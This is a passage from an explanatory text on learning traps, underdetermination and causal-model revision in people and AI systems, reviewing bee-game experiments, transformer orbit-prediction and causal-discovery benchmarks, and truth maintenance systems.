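Suppose someone drinks grapefruit juice while taking a medicine that interacts with it, feels ill, and blames the juice alone. She gives up grapefruit and the illness doesn't come back. Her belief fits everything that happens from then on, although the juice would have been harmless without the medicine. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, call this kind of false belief, which persists despite extensive experience, a learning trap.

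They studied such traps in a game with cartoon bees, which other researchers have since adapted. In one version, a player earns 1 point for approaching a safe bee and loses 3 for approaching a dangerous one. A player who avoids a bee earns no points and doesn't find out whether it was dangerous. Suppose a bee is dangerous only if it has two legs and a dotted body. A player who loses points by approaching one of these bees may conclude that all dotted bees are dangerous.

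| Bee | Truth | What this player does | What the player learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six legs, striped | safe | approaches | it is safe |
| Two legs, striped | safe | approaches | it is safe |
| Six legs, dotted | safe | avoids | nothing |
| Two legs, dotted | dangerous | avoids | nothing |

The player's rule is wrong only about six-legged dotted bees, and the player never approaches those. With equal numbers of each kind, the rule yields 8 points per 16 bees, compared with 12 for the correct rule. Rich and Gureckis argue that selective attention causes the trap. Once the body pattern seems to explain everything, the player pays less attention to the legs and is less likely to notice that the combination of pattern and legs matters.

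Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, tested how much the trap depends on missing feedback and on early experience. Some players found out about a bee only if they approached it, while others found out about every bee. The researchers also varied the order of the first 24 bees. The table shows the share of players using a one-feature rule at the end.

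| Order of the first bees | Feedback only on approached bees | Feedback on every bee |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 21.3% | 5.3% |
| One feature seems to be enough at first | 42.7% | 8.0% |
| Every kind of safe bee comes before a dangerous one | 28.9% | 3.7% |

A misleading start doubled the share of players in the trap, but only when they received no feedback on the bees they avoided. The order meant to protect players did not reliably help. In a repeat of the experiment with different images, this order reduced the use of one-feature rules but did not increase the number of players who found the correct rule.

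Rich and Gureckis had also tried several ways to draw attention to more than one feature, such as hiding some features or making individual bees easier to tell apart, but none worked. Lee, Li and colleagues (2023) report in *Learning traps lead to change blindness in dynamic environments* that another group had more success by regularly showing players how their earnings compared with the best possible score. Players could tell from this comparison that something was wrong with their rule, which they could not tell from their own results alone.

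### Learning from someone else's choices

Watching another person could also help, because that person may approach the bees that the learner avoids. Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis (2024), in *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?*, tested this in three experiments with 552 participants. Their bees had four features, and participants lost 5 points for approaching a dangerous one. After playing alone, about 40% of participants were using a one-feature rule, and fewer than 20% had found the correct one. Playing a second round alone did not significantly change the number using a one-feature rule.

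Other participants spent the second round watching a partner's choices, without seeing the results. After watching a computer partner that followed the correct rule, a third of the 27 people in the trap learned the rule, compared with none of the 19 who continued alone. When participants could also read a description of the partner's rule, about 80% of those in the trap learned it.

A partner with a different wrong rule can provide useful evidence too. If I avoid all dotted bees and you avoid all two-legged ones, you will approach the six-legged dotted bees that I avoid. But fewer than 10% of people in the trap learned the correct rule from watching such a partner, and only a little over 25% did when they could also read the partner's rule. The researchers suggest that people may copy a partner either completely or not at all, or may ignore a partner who seems incompetent.

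The researchers found no significant benefit from live human partners, but this is weak evidence because only 15 people in the trap had a partner whose rule could have helped them.

Budiono and colleagues reported five experiments in *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps* (2025), and again found that most people in the trap stayed there after watching a partner who followed the best rule. The main obstacle was working out the rule from the partner's choices, since a few choices can fit several rules.

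### What happens when the rule changes

A learning trap can also keep people from noticing that the world has changed. Lee and colleagues let people play the bee game for 64 rounds and then changed which combination of features was dangerous. For example, two-legged bees with single wings might become safe and two-legged bees with double wings dangerous.

Someone who avoids all two-legged bees would never encounter this change. Of the 21 players in this position, 19 were still using the same rule at the end, and none of the 21 noticed the change. Among players who had learned the correct two-feature rule before the change, 69% noticed it.

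Even among players with a one-feature rule, about two thirds noticed the change when it affected bees they were approaching, and most gave up their old rule. But most of them didn't find the new one.

### How much do the bee experiments tell us about causes?

The bee experiments are about categories and rewards, so they are only indirect evidence about causal models. Players use legs and dots as signs of danger, but they don't have to believe that the dots make a bee dangerous. Nobody asks them what would happen if someone painted over the dots.

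The researchers also infer people's rules from their choices. Liu and colleagues, for instance, counted a player as following a rule in a block of 16 bees if at least 15 choices matched it. A player who suspects that some dotted bees are safe but doesn't want to risk losing 3 points will make the same choices as one who is sure they are all dangerous. Losses do seem to matter. In an earlier experiment that Liu and colleagues describe, players lost 1 point for approaching most bees and earned 3 for approaching the rare combination, and far fewer people fell into the trap.

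Still, the same mechanism applies to causal learning whenever a person's choices determine what evidence they see. The woman who gave up grapefruit juice keeps her false causal belief because, like the player who avoids dotted bees, she never sees the evidence that would correct it. The experiments with blickets, patterned blocks and magic eggs are closer to causal learning. In those experiments, people had trouble moving beyond their first ideas even though the evidence was in front of them and they didn't have to give up anything to see it.

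### When holding on makes sense

A wrong model can be better than none. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, players who received feedback only on the bees they approached finished with an average of 123 points if they mostly used the correct rule, 98 if they mostly used an incorrect one-feature rule, and 85 if they followed neither. Someone who gives up a one-feature rule before finding a better one may therefore lose points.

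Testing a belief can also cost more than it is worth. Suppose a player who avoids dotted bees thinks there is a probability p that the six-legged ones are safe, and that approaching one would settle the question. If it is dangerous, the player loses 3 points. If it is safe, the player gains 1 point now and 4 more in each later block of 16 bees. With N blocks left, the test is worthwhile on average if

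p(1 + 4N) > 3(1 − p), or p > 3 / (4 + 4N).

With five blocks left, p has to be above 12.5% for testing a bee to be worthwhile. A player who is 95% sure that these bees are dangerous would therefore be right not to test one, given that belief. The mistake is becoming so sure after a few early experiences.

Considering more hypotheses also takes effort, and Gelpi and colleagues point out that small changes to a current idea work well when the idea is roughly right. Lucas and colleagues add that adults' expectations usually help them, because OR rules are probably more common than AND rules in everyday life. Adults also have to make good decisions now, while children can risk more mistakes because someone looks after them. *When Younger Learners Can Be Better (or at Least More Open-Minded)* (Gopnik, Griffiths and Lucas, 2015) describes younger minds as more flexible and exploratory but less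 efficient as a result.

People also do not always settle on one explanation. In three experiments, adults and toddlers aged 18 to 30 months saw evidence that fitted two causal hypotheses equally well, one about individual objects and one about the relation between them. The results suggest that both age groups kept both hypotheses in mind and used whichever suited the later test.

Holding on to an old belief is harder to justify when people have reason to expect a change, because the belief may no longer be true and testing it becomes more valuable. Lee and colleagues warned another 102 players that the dangerous features might change once during the game. The warning helped players who had already learned the correct two-feature rule to learn the new one. But among players whose one-feature rule kept them from seeing the change, 93% were still using a one-feature rule at the end, and only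 one person noticed the change.

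## Do AI systems learn causal models that fit but do not carry over?

AI systems often learn models that predict their training data well but fail in new settings. As with people and simpler programs, the main reason is that several models fit the data, and the system's design or the examples it trained on can determine which one it adopts. Language models also often fail to find any causal model that fits.

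### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their paths. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers cases that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as what happens when something knocks a planet off its path.

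In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, would learn only to predict orbits, as Kepler did, or also learn Newton's laws, which explain them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems it had not been trained on.

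The researchers then trained the network a little further to predict the force on a planet, which should be easy for a network that already tracks masses and distances. Its predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five laws left out distance. A simple method that started from the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law all five times.

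The network clearly had no usable version of Newton's law, but it didn't necessarily contain five laws of gravity either. A formula search returns a formula for any set of numbers, and when those numbers are poor predictions, the formula can easily change from sample to sample.

Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. A small dataset leaves many ways to continue, so a learner's choice among them reveals its inductive bias. The probe trains copies of a network on many small, made-up tasks in which the right answer depends only on the true state of the system. For a planet, the state consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. For tasks with yes-or-no answers, the probe then measures two things on new inputs:

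- the probability that a copy gives two inputs the same answer when their states are the same
- the probability that it gives them different answers when their states differ.

Both are necessary, because a network that always answered yes would score perfectly on the first. For orbits, where answers are numbers, the researchers used a version that measures how well one answer predicts another. The transformer often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

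Networks trained on the board game Othello show where such a bias can come from. The next move they ranked highest was legal more than 99% of the time, but on new tasks they tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. Choosing a legal next move doesn't require telling such boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the path of a planet and the force at 10 of 450 points, without mentioning that the numbers were forces. Within one solar system, the force times the squared distance is constant, so one known value is enough to work out the rest. Most of the predictions were still poor. The test used only five solar systems for each model, and stronger models have since replaced all three.

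### A shorter memory produces a different model

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the transformer's failure to its design, including the way positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network began with no information about which bins were neighbors. Even after training, it had only a rough map of space, and a network can't calculate a force that depends on distance without accurate distances.

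Liu and colleagues entered the positions as ordinary numbers instead. They also added noise during training so the network would learn to handle its own small errors. Its predictions improved, but it still didn't learn Newton's law. It learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. The network learned a Newtonian model only when they cut the context length, the number of past positions it could use, to two.

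Newton's law explains why two is enough. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at a constant speed, and the last adds the sun's pull, which depends on the planet's current position. A network given only two positions has to compute that pull, but one given 100 can instead fit an ellipse through them and continue along it.

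To find out which model a network had learned, the researchers scored how accurately they could read each quantity from its internal activity, with 1 being perfect.

| Context length | Force | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks with long contexts predicted orbits more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who compared the long-context and short-context networks on more orbits of the same kind would therefore have chosen Kepler's model. The context length acted as an inductive bias, and the researchers knew which length to try because they already knew Newton's law. Scientists studying a system with unknown laws would not have that advantage.

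If a passing object knocked a planet onto a new path, the Newtonian network should need only two positions on that path, while the Keplerian network would still be fitting an ellipse to points from the old path. Liu and colleagues expect this kind of advantage, but they call it speculation and did not test it. Being able to read the force from a network also doesn't prove that the network uses it.

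Even the Newtonian network would not carry over to every new setting. The sun had the same mass in all of the training data, and two positions aren't enough to calculate how strongly a heavier sun would pull.

### Assumptions hidden in the training data

Researchers have also trained transformers to find causes directly, using many artificial datasets labeled with the correct causal arrows. The trained network then predicts the arrows for a new dataset. Some had hoped this would avoid the need for assumptions such as linear effects or non-Gaussian noise.

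Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Amortized Causal Discovery with Transformers*, tested the simplest case, in which one variable affects another and a neural network has to identify the cause. They trained a network on 15,000 datasets. It usually made few mistakes on new datasets from the same kind of causal model. When the effects had a different mathematical form from those in training, such as nonlinear instead of linear, its accuracy was about the same as chance.

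The training data act as a prior. A network trained only on linear effects learns a method that works for linear effects, much as if a researcher had chosen an algorithm that assumes linearity. Montagna and colleagues got better results by training on several kinds of causal model together. The network then works in more settings, but its assumptions are harder to see because nobody has written them down.

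### Running the causal models that language models write

*ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether language models can write a complete causal model that a computer can run. Most other tests of causal reasoning in language models require an answer or a set of arrows showing which variables affect which. Each problem in *ReplaySCM* describes a system of on-off variables and lists what happened under several interventions. The language model must write a logical formula for every variable that has causes. A program then runs the formulas on those interventions and on others that the language model has not seen.

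For example, suppose the data show that Y is off when A and B are both off and on when only one of them is on, but never include a case where both are on. The rules "A or B" and "exactly one of A and B" both fit. An intervention that switches on both A and B would show which rule is correct.

The table shows the results for 250 problems in which the language models were not given the causal order of the variables. The last two rows show conventional programs for comparison.

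| System | Fitted all the training interventions | Also correct on all the new ones | Share of fitting models that carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 62.8% | 29.2% | 46.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.6% | 16.4% | 39.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29.6% | 9.6% | 32.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.8% | 10.4% | 45.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.4% | 12.0% | 65.2% |
| bnlearn plus a formula search | 99.6% | 62.0% | 62.3% |
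| Exact formula search | 90.0% | 53.6% | 59.6% |

GPT-5.4 failed to find a fitting causal model for more than a third of the problems. More than half of the fitting models it did find gave at least one wrong result under the new interventions. On average, though, its fitting models got 84% of the new interventions completely right.

The conventional programs found a fitting model for almost every problem, but about 40% of those models also failed on new interventions. This suggests that the failures arose because several different models could fit the same training interventions. To check, Batzoglou added training interventions to 100 of the problems until extensive searches found no other model that fitted. After that, every language-model answer that fitted the training interventions was also correct on all the new ones.

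So the gap between the two scores came from underdetermination, at least in these problems, and more evidence of the right kind closed it. Even with the extra evidence, language models still had trouble finding a causal model that fit. They did worse when they did not know the order of the variables. When Batzoglou also hid which variables had no causes, GPT-5.4 found a fitting model for only 8% of the problems.

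When the order was hidden, GPT-5.4 scored 0.891 out of 1 for its arrows but got every arrow right in only 28% of its usable answers.

These scores may understate what language models can do now. The models tested had to answer directly, without running code to check their formulas, and the comparison predates the strongest models of late 2026.

### Asking for a second model that fits

In another task, Batzoglou gave the language models a causal model that fitted the data and asked for a different one that also fitted. The language models also had to name an intervention that would distinguish the two causal models and give a case in which their predictions differed.

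They were much better at this. On 100 problems with the order hidden, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 95% of the time, although it had found its own fitting model for only 11% of the same systems. The corresponding rates were 84% and 62% for GPT-5.4, and 70% and 28% for Claude Opus 4.6. Some weaker models still did poorly, such as Kimi K2 Thinking, which succeeded 18% of the time.

Language models can therefore often find a rival explanation when someone asks for one and supplies a starting point. Most successful answers were small changes to the supplied model, and Batzoglou had picked problems in which a rival was known to exist. The results don't show that language models would look for rivals without being asked, or that they would find one with a very different structure.

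### Do language models also prefer OR rules?

Like adults, language models can favor causes that work alone. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that language models reliably identify OR rules on the blicket machine but fail on AND rules. Researchers have reduced this bias by sampling several hypotheses from a language model and eliminating those the evidence contradicts.

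Samiei and colleagues let six language models and a group of adults choose their own tests on the four-object machine. Two objects were active, and an answer counted as correct only if it identified the active objects and the rule. For each rule, there were 51 adults and 24 attempts by each language model.

| Learner | Correct with an AND rule | Correct with an OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 67% | 94% |
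| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Everyone did worse with AND rules, but GPT-5 did only slightly worse and outperformed the adults, so the weakness is not a fixed feature of language models. GPT-5's successful attempts at AND rules averaged 10.4 tests, compared with 11.2 for successful adults.

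A gap also does not prove that a learner is biased, because AND rules take more work to identify. Suppose a learner tests each of the four objects alone. If the rule is OR, two of them light the machine, and the learner has the answer. If the rule is AND, the machine stays dark all four times, and the learner still has to distinguish among 11 possible groups of active objects: six pairs, four trios and the full set.

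Language models don't share every human bias. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* compares more than 20 of them with people on problems where two causes share an effect, like the two coins and the bell. After the bell has rung, learning that the first coin is heads lowers the chance that the second is heads from 2/3 to 1/2. In problems like this, people tend to lower their estimates too little, but most of the language models did not show this bias.

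People also seemed to allow for causes the problem didn't mention, while most language models followed the stated rule more strictly. This makes language models more accurate when the description is complete, but it could hurt them in a new setting, where the unmentioned cause may be the one that has changed, like the air pressure in the boiled egg example.

Alderete and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents on a task in which the rule changes partway through. The prompt mentioned AND and OR rules but not that the rule could change. A structured plan for exploring and checking hypotheses produced 94% of the improvement in accuracy. A separate monitor helped by stopping agents from committing too early to the old rule. But the researchers had built the idea of a changing rule into the monitor, so the agents didn't have to infer this on their own.

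### More experiments in the training data

If language models confuse correlation with causation, training them on more experimental results is an obvious remedy. Xun (2026) tried this in *Evidence-Type Competition*, using small transformers trained from scratch on artificial worlds.

In all 50 test worlds, a hidden cause made the correlation negative when the true effect was positive. Severity of illness can do this when doctors give higher doses of a helpful medicine to sicker patients. Patients on high doses will then recover less often, even though raising a patient's dose would improve the chance of recovery.

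Xun raised the share of interventional training data from 0% to 100% in six steps, then tested the models on worlds that gave them only observations. The models got the direction of the effect right 50%, 30%, 20%, 40%, 40% and 40% of the time. Xun attributes the 50% to blind guessing. With more interventional data, the models predicted larger effects, but still in the wrong direction.

No method can reliably account for a hidden cause using observations alone, which makes this result less surprising. Xun also chose these worlds because the correlation in them was misleading, so following it may have been a sensible guess in other worlds.

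A second comparison is more informative because some of the models also received the results of experiments on the cause in question. All the models were trained entirely on interventional data, and each received the same type of records in training as in the test.

| Records the model could see | Right direction | No clear effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 worlds | 14 | 29 |
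| Half observations, half experiments | 18 worlds | 13 | 19 |
| Experiments only | 41 worlds | 5 | 4 |

The model with mixed records had the experimental evidence it needed, but it often relied on the observations. When Xun deleted the observations from its records without retraining it, the model got the direction right in seven of nine worlds. Doubling the number of experiments while keeping the observations did not have this effect, and the model got four of eight right. The model had learned to use experimental results, but the observations overrode them.

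These last two tests were very small. Xun also found that the models had learned to expect positive effects, which may have helped them because the true effect was always positive. A larger model with 0.93 billion parameters still reversed the direction more often with mixed records (31.8%) than with experiments only (6%). But with experiments only, it usually predicted no clear effect and was right in just 14 of 50 worlds. All of these models are tiny by commercial standards, so the study doesn't show that larger models fail in this way, though it is worth checking whether they do.

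### Is there a limit that training cannot overcome?

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that the usual ways of training language models can't teach them to distinguish causal models with nearly identical statistics. They start from Corr2Cause, a test in which a language model reads which variables are correlated or independent and decides whether a causal claim follows. GPT-4 scored 29.1 out of 100. A small model trained on examples from the test scored 92.0, but models trained this way do much worse when only the variable names change.

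Their proof treats a language model as a scoring rule. It turns each problem and possible answer into a list of numbers, multiplies these by a set of weights and adds up the results. If the weights have a total size of at most B, the lists have a size of at most κ, and two lists have a similarity of at least 1 − δ, then their scores differ by at most

Bκ√(2δ).

With B = 10, κ = 1 and δ = 0.0002, for example, the difference is at most 0.2. A difference of 1 would require B to be at least 50. Roy and Parbhoo argue that as causal graphs get larger, their descriptions overlap more, so δ shrinks towards zero and the required weights grow without limit.

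The argument assumes that training adjusts the weights but hardly changes the lists of numbers that represent the texts. This is doubtful because neural networks can also learn new representations, so two almost identical texts can end up far apart, as a sentence and its negation should. The formula also assumes that the two lists have the same magnitude. If every number in one list is twice the matching number in the other, their similarity is perfect and δ is zero, but their scores can still differ.

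Even if the assumptions hold, the limit tightens slowly. Roy and Parbhoo estimate that δ shrinks with the square of the number of variables, so going from 6 variables to 24 makes the largest possible difference in scores four times smaller. This makes the task harder, but not impossible, for a graph of any given size.

The paper's main example also has a problem. It compares a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, with a fork, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃, and wrongly states that the two are not Markov equivalent. The gas grill example showed that these structures are equivalent, so the comparison reveals a limit of the evidence rather than of language models.

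Roy and Parbhoo propose asking a language model a series of simpler questions about what would change under an intervention, while a separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each causal graph. This raised GLM-5.1's score on Corr2Cause from 34.2 to 93.2, which suggests that breaking the problem into steps helps a lot. However, nobody carries out the interventions, and the language model answers from the same text as before, so its answers can't add the evidence needed to distinguish a chain from a fork. The proof that the method finds the right graph assumes that these answers are right more often than not.

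They also tested graphs with up to 24 variables. On the largest, their method answered 79.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.1% for a model trained on examples. But the correct answer to every question in this test was no, so a program that always output no would have scored 100%.

### Does scale remove causal confusion?

The worry that AI systems learn the wrong causes is older than today's language models. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's actions. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings that show a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program may learn to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded braking well, but when the program drives by itself, the light stays off until the program brakes, so it may not brake when it needs to. Researchers call this kind of mistake causal confusion.

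Participants in an online forum discussion from the time of GPT-3 disagreed about whether larger models and more data would solve the problem. The pessimists gave an example in which 80% of people in shorts want ice cream when it is sunny and 20% when it is not, but the data don't record the weather. If half of the people in shorts were out in the sun, a model will learn that 50% of people in shorts want ice cream. In a place where 90% of them are out in the sun, the true figure is 74%. Adding an equal amount of data from that place moves the model's estimate to 62%, which is wrong for both places.

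The optimists replied that a large network could infer the weather from other clues, such as sunscreen. They also argued that true causal structure summarizes varied data better than shallow patterns do, so larger models should tend to learn it instead. And because people have written a great deal about causes, a model could learn from text that wearing shorts doesn't make people hungry. The pessimists doubted that such knowledge would hold up in unfamiliar cases.

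Some of these weaknesses fade in stronger AI models, as GPT-5's results with AND rules show. Stronger AI models can search more hypotheses and draw on more background knowledge. But the conventional programs in Batzoglou's test were already very good at finding causal models that fitted the data, and many of those causal models still failed until he added the missing interventions.

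## When should a learner go back instead of patching its model?

A learner should go back when several failed predictions rest on the same earlier assumption, because patching only its latest conclusion leaves that assumption in place. To notice the shared assumption, the learner needs a record of what each conclusion rests on. Sometimes going back isn't enough, because the learner never considered the right kind of model.

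### What a failed prediction leaves open

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early 20th century that scientists can't test a hypothesis on its own. To get a prediction from it, they have to add other assumptions, such as how their instruments work. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of those assumptions is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes one of Duhem's examples. The theory that light is a stream of particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but an experiment by the physicist Léon Foucault indicated the opposite. Duhem thought physicists could still have kept the idea that light consists of particles by changing other assumptions, such as how the particles move through water.

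The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended this argument to all knowledge. He held that people can keep any belief, whatever happens, if they change enough of the others, though in practice they prefer the change that disturbs their beliefs least. Larry Laudan, another philosopher, objected that a response can be possible without being reasonable. Someone who sees no brick houses on Elm Street could decide they are hallucinating and keep believing the houses are there, but this would be a poor choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Quine's behalf that our standards for a reasonable response are also beliefs that we might have to revise.

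Even with good standards, it can be hard to tell in advance whether a patch will work. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an eighth planet, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried the same patch for Mercury, proposing a planet called Vulcan between it and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein replaced Newton's theory. Both patches were reasonable because astronomers could check them by looking for the planet.

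### Patching, going back and enlarging

The machine with three objects allows the same range of responses. Suppose a learner has seen the machine light up with A and B together and stay dark with C alone, and has concluded that only A is active. The learner then tries A alone, and the machine stays dark.

The learner can patch its model by supposing that the machine misfired, as some adults may do when they explain away evidence. It can go back to an earlier step, either choosing A over B or assuming that only one object is active. Or it can expand its hypothesis space to include rules that change over time.

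| Response | New model | A alone again | A and B again | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Only A is active, and the machine misfired once | lights | lights | dark |
| Go back to the choice of A over B | Only B is active | dark | lights | lights |
| Go back to the single-cause assumption | A-and-B | dark | lights | dark |
| Enlarge the hypothesis space | Only A was active, but it has stopped working | dark | dark | dark |

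All four models explain the three results so far. The patch is the smallest change, but that doesn't make it the most likely to be right.

### Recording what each belief rests on

Early AI programs often handled contradictions by undoing their latest step, a method called chronological backtracking. *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems* (Shapiro, 1998) gives the example of a program that has stored 100 statements when the next one reveals a contradiction. The program withdraws statement 100, checks whether the contradiction remains, then withdraws statement 99, and so on. If statement 3 caused the contradiction, the program has to withdraw 98 statements and then restore 97 of them.

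Stallman and Sussman (1976) introduced a better method, called dependency-directed backtracking, in *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis*. Their program analyzed electronic circuits and attached a justification to every fact it deduced, listing the rule and the earlier facts it had used. After a failure, it used these justifications to narrow its search.

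A learner with the three-object machine could keep a similar record.

| Number | Belief | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine always responds the same way to the same objects | assumption |
| 2 | Only one object is active | assumption |
| 3 | The active object is A or B | 1, 2 and the test of A and B together |
| 4 | The active object is A | 3 and a guess |
| 5 | The machine hums because it has a fan | assumption |
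| 6 | A alone will light the machine | 1 and 4 |

When A alone fails to light the machine, belief 6 is false. Chronological backtracking first gives up the fan, which is unrelated to the problem. It then replaces the guess of A with B, finds that this fits, and stops. Dependency-directed backtracking keeps the fan and traces belief 6 back to assumption 1, assumption 2 and the guess, any of which could be wrong.

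One failure doesn't show whether the guess or one of the assumptions behind it is wrong, so trying B next is still sensible. But if the machine also stays dark with B alone, at least one of assumptions 1 and 2 must be false, because if both were true, either A or B alone would have lit it. If the machine still lights every time the learner puts A and B on together, assumption 1 looks sound, and the learner should go back to assumption 2. Without assumption 2, A-and-B is the only one of the original 11 hypotheses that fits.

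Programs that keep such records are called truth maintenance systems, although the beliefs they track may be false. In *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, Doyle (1977) used recorded justifications to find the assumptions behind any belief. When such a program gives up an assumption, it also gives up every belief that depended on it, unless that belief has another justification. If the learner had opened the machine and seen that A was wired to the lamp, for example, it would have a separate reason to think A was active.

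De Kleer (1986), in *An assumption-based TMS*, labeled each conclusion directly with the sets of assumptions that support it. A program can then work with several incompatible sets at once and switch between them without undoing anything, which avoids most backtracking. It can also record that a set is contradictory and reject any larger set that contains it. Once "assumption 1, assumption 2 and A" has failed, the learner won't try that combination again with a different theory about the hum.

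Shapiro notes that each design has a drawback. Following long chains of justifications can be slow, and the chains can be circular. De Kleer's labels avoid these problems, but they leave out the intermediate steps, which help explain a conclusion.

### Choosing which assumption to give up

These systems can find the suspect beliefs, but Shapiro writes that it is much less clear how to choose among them. One system showed them all to the user. Researchers in a separate tradition, the logic of belief revision, proposed two rules: lose as little information as possible, and give up the least important or entrenched beliefs first. Shapiro knew of no working truth maintenance system that followed the first rule, but one system let users rank beliefs by importance.

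Both rules resemble Quine's preference for small changes, and they can protect the assumption that caused the problem. The assumption that only one object is active came early, supports several other beliefs, and may have worked on many previous machines. A learner that always protects such assumptions will keep revising its latest guesses. Shapiro mentions an analysis that found two formal proposals for belief revision amounted to chronological backtracking, the method that truth maintenance systems were meant to replace.

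A better guide is how well each assumption explains the failures. If A and B have each failed several times alone but always worked together, a learner who keeps the single-cause assumption has to suppose that the machine misfired every time one was tested alone and never when both were. Without that assumption, the learner can explain all the results by supposing that the machine needs both A and B.

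AI systems built on language models don't reliably make such revisions. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, cite an analysis in which AI agents doing research revised their beliefs after a refutation in only about a quarter of cases. Their own system gives each hypothesis a probability and a permanent log, and only recorded evidence can change the probability. One hypothesis started at 35% and was counted as refuted after evidence lowered it to 16%.

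They compared this system with an agent that planned its work but kept no such log, running each three times on a question about crystal structures. The planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and never explicitly updated a belief, though it may have revised beliefs without recording the change.

But a log doesn't guarantee hard tests. Across three research questions, the system with the log never overturned a hypothesis it had initially given a probability above 70%. Takahara and Mizoguchi say these hypotheses may have been good, or the system may not have tested them severely enough.

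### Adding new kinds of hypothesis

If every hypothesis in the space has failed, going back won't help, and the learner has to enlarge the space. Alderete and colleagues tested one way of doing this in 1,085 trials, in the study whose changing rule came up in the previous section. All four researchers work for Amigo AI, the company whose architecture they tested.

Their agents could place five objects on a machine like the one above. The machine lit only if two particular objects, say A and B, were both on it. After the agent had lit it a certain number of times, usually three, the rule changed without warning. In the hardest version, the machine then lit only if C, D and E were all on it.

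The researchers compared three agents. One had only the task description. Another also had a plan with four stages: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses and verify the answer. A third had the plan and a set of monitors. One monitor used a smaller language model to rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly recent results suggested that a rule had stopped working. If the rating was 6 or higher, the monitor alerted the agent that the rule seemed to have changed and added an investigation stage to the plan. The other monitors checked for signs that the order of the objects mattered, that chance was involved, or that ordinary rules were not enough.

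The table shows the results of the hardest version, with 50 trials per agent.

| Agent | Correct in all trials | Gave the old answer after triggering the change | Correct in trials where it lit the machine again after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan or monitors | 70% | 14% | 73.3% (22 of 30) |
| Plan | 68% | 28% | 93.9% (31 of 33) |
| Plan and monitors | 90% | 6% | 95.3% (41 of 43) |

In the last column, the plan raised accuracy by 20.6 percentage points and the monitors added another 1.4, so the plan accounts for 94% of the improvement. The plan helped agents search the ten possible groups of three objects. The agent without the plan made eight errors in these trials, and each time it answered that all five objects were active.

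Alderete and colleagues treat the trials in the middle column as a trap rather than a failure of reasoning, because the agent answered before it had seen evidence of the change. They adopted this distinction only after early runs revealed the problem. They also sorted trials by how often the machine lit, not by how many tests the agent made, so an agent that saw A and B fail after the change but still answered "A and B" would be in the same group.

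Across all trials, the plan alone brought no improvement, and accuracy rose by 22 points when the monitors were added. The researchers didn't test monitors without a plan, so we can't tell how much the monitors would achieve alone.

The benefit was also limited to certain conditions. When the new rule was easy, with a single object lighting the machine, the full system was correct in 89.1% of trials and the agent with neither component in 87.3%. The researchers found no reliable benefit in two other conditions:

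- When the right pair lit the machine only 70% of the time, the three agents scored 76.7%, 76.7% and 73.3%. The monitor detected the role of chance in 77% of trials, but the new stage gave the agent no good way to weigh uncertain evidence.
- When the order of the objects mattered, the full system scored 30% and the agent with neither component 20%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

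More exploration could lower the score. In another set of trials, the rule changed only after the fifth success. The agent with neither component got every trial right, mostly by answering before the change. The full system explored further, more often triggered the change just before answering, and got 84% right.

The designers had written every new kind of hypothesis in advance, including the changing rule. All the agents used models from one family, and the researchers refined the task and the architecture over many runs.

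### Keeping the alternatives

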